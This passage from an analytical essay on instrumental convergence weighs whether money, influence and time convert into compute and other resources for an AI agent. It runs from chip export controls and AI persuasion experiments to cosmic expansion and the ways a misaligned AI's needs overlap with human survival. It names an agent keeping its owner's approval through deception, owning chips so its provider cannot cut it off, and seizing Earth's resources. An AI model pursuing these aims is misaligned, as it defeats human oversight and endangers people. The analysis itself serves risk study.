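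Offering more money doesn't get around the ban, because the obstacle is the law rather than a shortage. In the formula, *k* is therefore zero for a lawful purchase. A buyer might pay a smuggler instead, but the chips would come without a warranty or official support, and the buyer might lose both the chips and the money.

The rules leave a large gap because they don't stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. A company that only wants to train a model may lose little by renting chips abroad. But it gives up control, because its provider could cut it off and the US government could close the gap. An agent that expected a conflict with its provider would have a strong reason to prefer owning its chips.

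Older chips are available inside China too. In October, a provider in eastern China was asking 84,000 yuan a month for each eight-chip H100 server on a five-year contract, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. That is 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, or about $2.20. A buyer in Beijing offered slightly more, according to the same outlet's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*, which also lists servers with the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, at about half the price.

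These rents are lower than the $2.74 in the transaction index, although the comparison is loose because longer contracts usually have lower hourly prices. We can't tell from the rents how the chips got to China, but they suggest that the controls haven't made H100s especially expensive there. The controls therefore probably affect mainly the newest chips. A Chinese company can't lawfully own the best hardware, but it can still buy access to compute.

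### Turning compute back into money

Renting out an H100 for every hour of the year at $2.74 an hour would bring in about $24,000. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $980, or 4% of the income. The owner also has to pay for the chip, the building and staff, but after that, it can turn compute into money at very little further cost.

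Large sellers have the opposite problem to large buyers, because putting many more chips on the market would lower the rent. This was a minor worry in late 2026, when rents were rising. On 28 November the B200's "implied" rental price was $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B300's rental price fell 5.7% that week, to $10.85, so an owner could not assume that every chip would gain value.

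Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells computing on a much larger scale. Its third-quarter revenue was $46 billion, up 39% from a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. Multiplying by four gives an annual run rate of $184 billion. The quarterly figure is reliable because it comes from Amazon's published results, but it includes storage, databases and other services as well as AI. Run rates for private AI companies call for more caution because they often come from unnamed sources, and extrapolating from one good month can overstate a year's revenue.

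High revenue doesn't mean the cloud companies have recovered their investment. AWS's capital spending in the quarter was over $50 billion, more than its revenue. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow (cash from running the business minus capital spending) of about -$45 billion, compared with $36 billion a year earlier.

That is weak evidence that compute converts badly into money, because the companies paid for the equipment up front and will use it for years. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres seven to forty. Part of its shortfall came from a European fine and from building up stocks of chip systems to sell.

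The return also depends on how the company uses its chips. Meta says its AI model Muse takes a lot of compute to run, and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, the same chips could earn far more. But Meta was reassuring investors when it said this, and competitors with similar improvements could force it to lower its prices.

### How much, and how soon

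An agent with a few million dollars can treat money as a general resource. It can rent chips this week, stop when it has finished and spend the rest on something else. Its orders are too small to affect the price. It needs only a lawful way to hold and spend the money, or a person to do so for it.

An agent with billions of dollars and only a few months mostly buys what others already have. It can outbid other renters, buy a company that owns a data centre or pay someone for a turbine reservation. This may suit the agent, since it gets the compute either way. But it has to find owners willing to sell, and each purchase raises the price. It would do better to make many smaller purchases in different markets, unless the same shortage of memory or power affects all of them.

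With the same billions and five years, the agent can pay for capacity that wouldn't otherwise exist. It then relies less on taking capacity from other buyers and more on its own forecasts. A factory that opens in 2031 is valuable only if the agent still needs its products, so the agent needs patience and a stable plan as well as money.

Some of the constraints may loosen sooner. TrendForce expects prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 but by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would still be very high. New memory plants should help more from 2028, and designs that use less memory could help before then. Demand could also fall if buyers run out of money or confidence. The four cloud companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value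 after their third-quarter results, and if investors forced them to cut back, other buyers would get more compute for their money even without new factories.

To measure how much new capacity money creates, researchers could follow unusually large orders and record what other buyers received, how much total output changed, and when. Price data isn't enough, because prices rise whether new demand adds supply or only moves it between buyers. If an extra billion dollars added almost no output within a year but a great deal within five, slow construction would be the main limit on what money can buy. If output barely grew even after five years, agents would have more reason to seek control of the mines, machine makers and permits that limit it.

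## Whether influence converts into other resources

A company that can't buy an earlier delivery date for a turbine may still get one by persuading the manufacturer that its project is more urgent. Political scientists often define influence, or power, as the ability to get others to do something they wouldn't otherwise do. Persuasion, threats, promises and payment can all do this. Influence would be a general resource if an agent that gained it for one purpose could use it for most others.

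### Nuclear weapons and mayoral elections

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether influence converts into other resources. They call power "fungible" when it works in many areas of policy, so their use of the word is closer to "general" or "convertible".

The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a source of power works only on particular people and for particular purposes. The owner of an oil field can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't trade that ability for the leadership of the developing world, because politics has no equivalent of money.

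A source of power can even become a handicap. Baldwin writes that threatening voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a mayoral election in New Haven. Having nuclear weapons also makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations, even if it threatens nobody. Other people may react to what an agent could do with its resources, even if it does nothing. This is a problem for models like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, in which more resources never hurt.

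Baldwin was partly responding to analysts who said that the United States had enough power to win the Vietnam War but lacked the skill or will to use it. He objected that this explanation could excuse any mistaken estimate of a country's power. He thought it more useful to say that American forces were suited to other tasks, much as a strong hand at bridge may be a weak one at poker. Similarly, if we assume that an AI agent's influence converts into anything and blame every failure on the agent's lack of skill, no evidence could count against the assumption.

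### Troops and gold

In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, Robert Art (1996) defended the view that military power helps states outside military affairs, and described two ways this can happen.

Military power can help a government get other things through spill-over or linkage. Spill-over happens when military power changes the conditions for other dealings. After 1945, for example, American protection made it easier for Western European countries to open their economies to one another, because each had less to fear from its neighbours' growing strength. Linkage happens when a government deliberately ties military help to something else it wants. In 1967, West Germany's central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold while the West German and American governments were negotiating over the cost of keeping American troops in West Germany.

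Linkage is a form of exchange, but unlike someone who sells a painting, the United States still had its troops afterwards and could ask for something else later. An agent may therefore be able to convert the same influence many times, though each demand may use up some goodwill.

The West German promise also fits Baldwin's account, since it depended on West Germany wanting protection from the Soviet Union. Baldwin also doubted that military force reliably has the intended effects in other areas. Other scholars had claimed that military power helped the Soviet Union dominate Eastern Europe economically. He suggested in reply that the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia might have caused lasting resentment that made economic domination harder.

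Art also held that power becomes more fungible the more of it a state has. Baldwin answered him in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999) and later summarized the dispute in a handbook chapter, *Power and International Relations*. He points out that rich people can buy more than poor people, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's.

Baldwin is right about what the word means, but an agent deciding how much influence to seek also has to consider thresholds. On a committee of eleven, one vote may get its holder very little, while six identical votes control the whole budget. A large buyer of chips gets less for each extra dollar, but an extra bit of influence can be worth far more than the previous one if it crosses a threshold. An agent close to a threshold therefore has a strong reason to seek a little more.

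The two sides partly agree. Baldwin accepts that some sources of power are much more fungible than others, and expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank high. He would start by assuming that power is specific to a situation, and revise that assumption if the evidence requires. Art ranks force below wealth in fungibility. Guzzini (2010) writes in *Power analysis* that Art also accepts that nobody can measure power cleanly, but insists that leaders sometimes have a rough sense of one another's strength. Guzzini replies that such estimates are conventions, which help leaders bargain only as long as the leaders agree on them.

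Under both accounts, influence can be useful for more than one purpose, which is relevant to the convergence argument. But we can't say how much electricity or compute an agent could get for its influence without knowing whom it can influence and what it can get them to do.

### Power as a kind of money

The sociologist Talcott Parsons took the comparison with money further in 1963, arguing that power circulates through a political system much as money circulates through an economy. People accept a banknote because they expect others to accept it, and they usually obey an official without checking what force stands behind the order. A government makes more demands than it could enforce all at once, just as a bank lends out more than it keeps in its vault. Either can collapse if everyone tests it at once. The analogy explains well why power depends on confidence, but it doesn't give power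 a unit or a price, so a minister can't exchange a measured amount of her authority for other goods.

### Claims that others honour

Institutional resources, such as money, property titles and offices, depend on other people's recognition. Energy doesn't, so stolen electricity runs a motor as well as purchased electricity. But the owner of a frozen bank account can't spend the money in it, even though the balance hasn't changed. Similarly, a dismissed minister keeps her knowledge and her friends, but civil servants stop carrying out her orders.

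Other people can therefore take away an institutional resource without physical access to its holder. A bank can stop an agent from using an account just by changing a record, whereas to stop it from using a generator, someone would have to disconnect the generator, seize it or cut off its fuel.

Recognized ownership also has a large advantage, because it lets an owner rely on courts and police instead of guards. An agent with no recognized claim to a power station would have to defend it against everyone who wanted it. An agent that needs other people's land, factories or labour usually needs this recognition, though Bostrom's self-copying probes would not need it in an uninhabited part of the universe.

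### What an AI agent can own

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, meaning something that can own property, owe debts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons without being human, so legislators could create a similar status for AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 instead passed laws against granting it.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs, such as AI systems, can form a binding contract even if no human reviews the terms. But the parties it binds are the people or companies that use the programs, not the programs themselves.

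Under American banking rules, an account also has to belong to a person or an organization, so an AI system can't be the customer. Before opening an account, a bank has to collect the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth for an individual, and verify the customer's identity. For most companies, it also has to identify a person who controls the company and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it.

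The theorem prover in the earlier examples therefore couldn't own a steel mill under present law. Its owner would sell the mill and buy the computers, perhaps on the prover's advice. An AI agent can still control money it doesn't own, as trading programs do when they buy and sell shares for an investment fund. But it needs the owner's permission, which the owner can withdraw. This gives the agent a reason to keep the owner's approval, whether by doing good work or by deception, and means that it may need influence over people before it can get money.

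### Debate champions and donations

There is now good evidence that AI systems can influence people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. They were not told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

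Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any group of humans did:

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved by humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

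The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When it was limited to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

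The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could bring in money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, some talked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group had an unrelated conversation. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The samples were large enough that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference: 1,528 people talked with the AI, 1,019 talked with a canvasser, and 341 were in the control group.

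Influence did convert into money here, but the sums were tiny, and nobody could give more than £1. The researchers paid participants around £12 an hour, or about £2 for a typical ten-minute conversation, which is far more than the extra 21 pence the charity received. The experiment wasn't designed to make a profit, so this doesn't show that AI is a poor fundraiser. But outside an experiment, an agent has to find people who will listen without being paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues say such long conversations are hard to reproduce.

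The money also went to a well-known charity, and the AI got none of it. People may be much less willing to give to an organization they have never heard of, or one that an AI runs. An AI raising money for Save the Children relies on the charity's reputation and bank account as well as its own skill.

The design may have favoured the AI in some ways. The human persuaders couldn't paste text into the chat and had to type every message, while a real campaign could send prepared answers. They were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might do better. The results may not apply to speech or in-person meetings.

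### After the conversation

Among the 2,782 participants who rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

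One conversation therefore gives an agent very little lasting influence, but the charity kept the first donation after the donor's enthusiasm had gone. An agent that needs a single decision, such as a signature on a permit, may need to persuade someone only briefly, while one that depends on an owner's permission to use money has to keep that permission for as long as it needs the money. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make people harder to persuade.

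These results suggest that the ability to persuade is more general than the influence it produces, although an agent can't exchange the ability itself for other resources. The AI systems beat the human persuaders on all ten policy topics, and one of them, given different instructions, also did better at raising money. But the influence an agent gains in a conversation about housing policy might not help it get a donation from the same person.

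### What would settle it

For states, researchers could compare the trade terms a military power gets from countries that need its protection with those it gets from similar countries that don't. If it got better terms only from countries that needed protection, that would support Baldwin's view that power is specific to particular relationships. If it got better terms from both, military power would convert into bargaining power much more widely than he assumed.

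Charities could test how well an AI's influence converts into money by running a fundraising trial in which people give as much of their own money as they like, without being paid to listen. The trial would include both famous and newly founded charities, and would tell some people that they were talking to an AI. Researchers could subtract the cost of reaching people from the donations and follow the donors for a year, with the AI talking to some of them repeatedly. If the AI raised much more than it cost, even for unknown charities, its influence would convert well into money. If it succeeded only for famous ones, an AI agent would first have to gain the trust of an organization that people already knew.

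## Time, and the shrinking part of the universe that can be reached

### Hours can't be saved

Omohundro and Bostrom both list time among the basic resources, but an agent can't store it, recover it or, strictly speaking, trade it. An hour passes whether or not anyone uses it, whereas a charity can keep a donation in the bank for a year. Someone who hires a bookkeeper for an hour is buying work, and the day is still 24 hours long for both of them.

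An agent can, however, buy more work per hour. Suppose a theorem prover needs 1,000 hours of computing on one machine and has 100 hours before a deadline. If the work can be split evenly across machines, the prover can turn money into computing by renting ten of them and finish by the same deadline.

Time spent thinking is different from time on the clock. The physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that a colder creature thinks more slowly, and proposed using temperature to measure thinking time. In the version given in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, a creature at 300 K lives through one unit of "subjective time" per second. At 3 K, the same unit takes 100 seconds. Time also passes more slowly for a fast traveller. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* calculates that a traveller could nearly reach the most distant accessible galaxies in about 100 years of their own time,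 although billions of years would pass outside the rocket.

Time is scarce only for an agent that has a deadline or prefers results sooner, and many goals involve neither. Time would be scarce for almost any goal only if some deadline applied to almost every agent, and the expansion of the universe might provide one.

### The affectable universe

The expansion of space is speeding up. Light sent from Earth today towards a very distant galaxy will never arrive, because the space in between grows too quickly. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the term "affectable universe" for everything that an action taken here and now could ever affect. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are today, and it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can observe.

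Every year this radius shrinks by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of galaxies lost each year is three times the share of the radius:

3 × 1/16,500,000,000 = 1/5,500,000,000

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. Longer delays lose these shares:

| Delay in years | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.02% |
| 100 million | 2% |
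| 1 billion | 20% |
| 10 billion | 80% |
| 150 billion | All but about 55 |

The last 55 are the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and which gravity holds together.

These figures are for travel at the speed of light. A spacecraft averaging a tenth of that speed would get a tenth as far and reach only a thousandth as many galaxies. But each year of delay would still put about the same share of them out of reach.

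### Six hours of sunlight

Bostrom's argument that resources are cheap to acquire relies on self-copying probes. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, work out what it would take to send such probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan has four steps:

1. Robots build a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw material into space.
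2. Factories turn about half of this material into mirrors and generators that orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mines. More power means faster mining, so the process speeds up. If each batch takes five years to process, Mercury is gone in about 31 years.
3. The completed swarm powers electromagnetic launchers that fire probes directly at the galaxies.
4. Each probe slows down with its own rocket, lands on a planet or asteroid, and makes copies of itself.

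The part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure partly by comparison with nature, where an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak tree. Most of a probe's mass at launch is fuel for slowing down.

| Rocket used for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached | Launch time at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
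| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These totals count only bright galaxies, which is one reason they are lower than Ord's. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes instead, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years. Even that delay would put only about one galaxy in 440,000 out of reach.

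Nobody has built any of these machines, and small changes in the assumptions can matter a great deal. At 99% of light speed, hitting a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to arrive at the most distant galaxies. The number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so with ten times as much dust it would be

31¹⁰ ≈ 800 trillion

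probes for each galaxy. Slower or better shielded probes would reduce the problem. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of their design.

### What a year of delay costs

The best-known argument about the cost of delay comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10¹³ stars, that advanced computers could get 10⁴² operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

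10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ per second. With ten billion biological people around each star instead, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years wastes no more than about 1% of the total. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, reducing the risk of never expanding by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. Perhaps because of this conclusion, the meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for the loss from failed expansion rather than delayed expansion.

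We can do the same calculation for one year with Ord's figure. Let *p* be the chance of success if an agent launches now, and let *d* be the amount by which another year of preparation would raise it. Waiting is better if

(*p* + *d*) × (1 − 1/5,000,000,000) > *p*

This is true when *d* is more than about *p*/5,000,000,000. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success should wait a year if waiting would raise that chance by more than one in ten billion, which even a single minor check might do.

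Waiting can also let an agent reach more galaxies if it leads to faster probes. The number of reachable galaxies depends on the cube of the probes' speed, so making them faster by one part in 15 billion offsets a year's delay. An agent whose probes travel at 10% of light speed would reach more galaxies even if it had to wait a billion years to raise that speed to 11%. It would lose 20% of the galaxies to expansion, but the higher speed would bring a third more within range. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

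### Rivals, starlight and impatience

The stars are also burning their fuel. The Sun has about five billion years left as an ordinary star, so a year's delay wastes at most about one part in five billion of its remaining light. This loss is about as small as the loss from expansion. It may matter even less to an agent with the technology to collect energy from matter falling into black holes. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole through the hot disc around it gives off 5.7%.

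Rivals are a much stronger reason to hurry than the expansion of the universe. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody else takes everything, the expected loss from waiting a year is 50 million times the loss from expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilization with no use for other galaxies might occupy them first, to stop rivals from using them or its own dissidents from escaping. They note that each side's defensive move would look like an attack to the other.

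Launching first doesn't guarantee arriving first, though. A probe traveling near the speed of light needs about a billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, ignoring expansion, so a rival that leaves a year later can still get there first if its probe is faster by slightly more than one part in a billion. An early start is therefore most useful for nearby targets, or if the first agent can prevent others from launching at all. Because of the second possibility, early control of Earth and the solar system is far more valuable than an early departure for distant galaxies.

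Rivals from elsewhere may be rare. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached us by now from 388 million galaxies, and we have seen no sign of any. This is fairly weak evidence, since they also think such probes could easily stay hidden.

Some agents are in a hurry because they care less about later results. As Bostrom notes, an expanding sphere of probes gains volume at a rate that grows with the square of time, although the gains are uneven because matter clumps into stars and galaxies. Discounting shrinks later gains exponentially, which eventually outweighs this growth. If matter were spread evenly, the value at the start of resources gained in year *t* would be proportional to

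*t*² × e^(−*rt*)

where *r* is the discount rate. At 1% a year, this is highest after 200 years, and 99.7% of the total value comes in the first thousand. Even at light speed, the probes would by then have covered only a small part of the Milky Way. Such an agent has a strong reason to start early, because each year of delay costs it about 1%, but the loss of distant galaxies is almost irrelevant to it.

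| Reason for haste | Share lost by waiting a year |
|---|---|
| Expansion of the universe | 1 in 5 billion |
| The Sun's remaining light | At most about 1 in 5 billion |
| A 1% yearly chance of losing everything to a rival | 1 in 100 |
| A discount rate of 1% a year | About 1 in 100 |

The last two percentages are only examples, but a yearly risk of one in a million would still matter 5,000 times as much as expansion.

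Goals can also have shorter deadlines of their own. Bostrom observes that someone who mainly wants to benefit people alive today has a reason to favour speed, because those people have to live long enough to enjoy the results. That person must weigh the danger of rushing against the number of people who would die during a delay.

### Goals that need distant galaxies

Expansion matters most to an agent that can always use more resources to further its goal, doesn't mind waiting, and doesn't care where things happen. A paperclip maximizer, for example, values a paperclip ten billion light years away as much as one on Earth. If it faces no rivals, it loses very little for each year it stays at home. Gallow's milk robot loses nothing by staying, because it will finish its errand long before any probe could leave the solar system.

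Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet would use distant matter for extra computing and defences. Only matter within half the radius of the affectable universe could serve this purpose, because a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light couldn't return or send a signal back from further away. The sphere within that distance contains an eighth of the affectable universe's volume and about two billion galaxies.

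*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) extends this to slower probes. If they travel at a fraction *v* of light speed, the share of the final civilization that can ever signal home is

1/(1 + *v*)³

Slower probes reach fewer galaxies, but they can report back from a larger share of those they reach. That share is an eighth at nearly light speed and a half at 26% of light speed.

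Nothing that left a galaxy beyond the limit after the probe arrived could ever reach the home planet, so computers there could not send back results and defences there would be pointless. An agent with purely local concerns therefore has no use for seven-eighths of the galaxies it could reach. The remaining two billion hold far more resources than a planet does, so Bostrom's argument still applies to them.

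How much a theorem prover gains from distant galaxies depends on its goal. If it wants as many proofs as possible anywhere, it gains from every galaxy, but if it wants a single enormous proof, it has to bring all the parts together in one place. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) makes the general point that an agent whose goal requires everything to stay in contact gains little beyond the largest cluster of galaxies that gravity will hold together. The Virgo cluster has about a thousand galaxies and is only 50 million light years away, so an agent with such a goal would have billions of years to set out.

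### Waiting for the cold

That 2017 paper, by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, is better known for its argument for waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's bound, falls with temperature. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang now keeps empty space at about 2.7 K, but it cools as space expands. In roughly 1.4 trillion years the temperature will stop falling at about 10⁻³⁰ K. By their argument, a joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today. Advanced aliens might therefore be dormant, which would explain why we don't see them. This idea is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the biological term for the dormancy of some animals in hot summers.

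Under this argument, an agent should delay only spending its resources. An agent that meant to compute in the distant future would still have to collect matter before expansion carried it away. But if waiting multiplied the value of energy so much, distant galaxies would add little to a shared calculation, because they would have to send their results within about 150 billion years, while space was still relatively warm. Ord estimates that even a billion galaxies might contribute no more than a single galaxy could achieve alone by waiting 500 billion years.

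Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument assumes an agent must release its waste heat into empty space. If the agent erases bits now using temperature differences between objects, and keeps the waste heat in matter it controls, it gives up nothing it could gain later from a colder universe.

They agree that waiting would help an agent that had used up all such differences. Its matter would then be at one temperature, *M*, and only the contrast with colder space, at temperature *B*, would be left. The number of bits it could erase is proportional to

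*M*/*B* − 1 − ln(*M*/*B*)

If the matter is at 300 K and space is at 3 K, this comes to about 94. If the agent waits until space has cooled to 0.3 K, it comes to about 992, more than ten times as much. An agent that uses the temperature difference right away cools its matter to 3 K, and then gains almost nothing when space cools further.

Even then, the agent may not have to wait. It could build a large insulated container, trap some of the cold radiation inside, and release its own heat there instead of into open space. Because it still controls the heat, it can still benefit from colder space later. It could repeat this until it ran out of matter for containers. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of space gives the agent another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter with no usable energy.

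Their reply seems right about the thermodynamics, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized the original argument fairly. They admit that their model leaves out much of what would happen in the distant future, such as the limits of insulation. Ord adds that hardware might never work reliably at such low temperatures, in which case the original argument would be too optimistic even on its own assumptions.

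### What would settle it

Astronomers could settle whether there is a cosmic deadline by measuring dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. They describe it by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Ord's figures assume that *w* is exactly −1, and when he wrote in 2021, the best estimates were within about 10% of that. Any value between −1 and −1/3 would give roughly similar results. Above −1/3, there would be no limit to how many galaxies an agent could eventually reach, so expansion would give it no reason to hurry. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so local goals would have a deadline too.

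Better measurements of the dust between galaxies would show whether fast probes could survive the journey. If they couldn't, an agent would have less to gain from leaving early, because it could reach far fewer galaxies.

The yearly risk from rivals matters much more than either measurement to an agent choosing when to act. Researchers could simulate competing agents that choose when to launch, how fast to travel and whether to stop others from launching. If later, faster probes usually overtook earlier ones, waiting would often be better. If the first agent to control a solar system could reliably keep everyone else from leaving it, even very patient agents would have a reason to hurry.

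## Where machine needs and human needs overlap

A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, would compete with people only if it had a use for the resources they need to live. If it needed only iron from the asteroid belt, for example, it would take nothing that people on Earth depend on.

### Seven resources

| Resource | Use to machines | Use to people | Substitutes |
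|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | Solar power | Food and warmth | Machines can use nuclear power or collect light in space. Crops need light on Earth |
| Land | Factories, mines, solar farms | Farms and homes | Machines can use deserts or leave Earth. People mostly can't |
| Electricity | Runs nearly everything | Heating, hospitals, water pumps | Many ways to generate it, few ways to do without it |
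| Water | Cooling, making chips | Drinking, farming | Machines can reuse it or cool with air. People can desalinate seawater |
| Minerals | Chips, wires, steel | Fertilizer, tools, buildings | Often, with some loss of performance |
| Atmosphere | Carries away waste heat | A climate that suits crops | Machines can radiate heat in space. People have nowhere else |
| Human bodies | Carbon and a little energy | Being alive | Machines can use coal, plants or rock |

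Machines have substitutes for nearly all the resources that they and people both need, while people have few. For example, farms need phosphate to fertilize crops such as wheat, which can't grow without it. One common type of battery also contains phosphate, but its makers could switch to another type. This flexibility helps people only when the substitute is cheaper for the machine or somebody makes the machine use it.

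### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimated that machines could release at most about 10¹⁵ watts of heat on Earth before seriously upsetting the climate. That is roughly 50 times the power humanity uses today. Spread over the planet, that heat would be about 2 watts per square metre, close to the heating effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Freitas called his estimate fairly liberal, and a safe limit would probably be much lower.

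If energy use doubled every year, as output does in Binder's fastest robot economy, it would pass 10¹⁵ watts in less than six years. Solar panels on the ground would add little heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. The limit applies mainly to nuclear power, fossil fuels and energy beamed down from space.

Chips can run at 80 °C, so a machine could tolerate a climate in which most crops would fail. It would have much less reason than people to limit warming.

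### Made of atoms

In the best-known statement of the conflict, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI need not love or hate you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats to a superintelligent agent and "certainly constitute physical resources".

We can estimate how valuable those resources are. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas studied tiny self-copying machines that eat living things. Such machines might consist largely of carbon, which makes up about 23% of the human body by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Living things also contain chemical energy, so they could supply both material and fuel. Taking 8.2 billion people with an average weight of 50 kilograms, and Freitas's figures for everything else, gives these amounts of carbon:

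| Where it is | Kilograms of carbon |
|---|---|
| Human bodies | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| All living things | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carbonate rock | About 10¹⁹ |

Coal, which is also a fuel, contains at least 100,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies. The chemical energy in those bodies is about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules, as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in 23 seconds. Bodies would be almost useless for building a machine out of aluminium oxide, another material Freitas considers, because they contain hardly any aluminium.

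People's bodies are therefore a poor reason for a machine to attack them. The remark is more convincing if it includes what keeps people alive. Caplan (2016) quotes a later version in which Yudkowsky says that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, meaning that the agent gives up other uses of the same resources. Those resources could include the land that grows your food and the sunlight that falls on it.

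### Taking the asteroids and the forests

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that even an agent that can get far more resources elsewhere in the universe will strip the Earth, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. Their reason is that the agent doesn't have to choose between the two. They are replying to Tipler's claim that resources are too abundant to fight over.

A square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. The plants and other living things on it hold about 10⁸ joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight. Both numbers come from Freitas, who assumed about ten kilograms of living matter per square metre.

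By his estimates, all living things together contain about 5 × 10²² joules. At its present rate, humanity would use that much energy in about 80 years, while the Sun emits it in about 0.00013 seconds. Forests could be a valuable fuel for an agent confined to Earth, but an agent that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gain very little from burning them.

Machines may also do better in space, since they need no oxygen, food or farmland and space has no weather. In orbit around the Sun at Earth's distance, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1.2 × 10⁸ joules a day, slightly more than the energy stored in the living matter on a square metre of land. An agent with few machines might therefore use them to build solar collectors instead of cutting down forests, but this would protect the forests only until it had machines to spare.

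Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same point about a completely indifferent agent. Such an agent compares the energy in the biosphere with the energy needed to get it, regardless of how much energy the Sun has. Soares adds that the agent could kill everyone without touching the biosphere by taking the Sun's light, which would freeze the Earth.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

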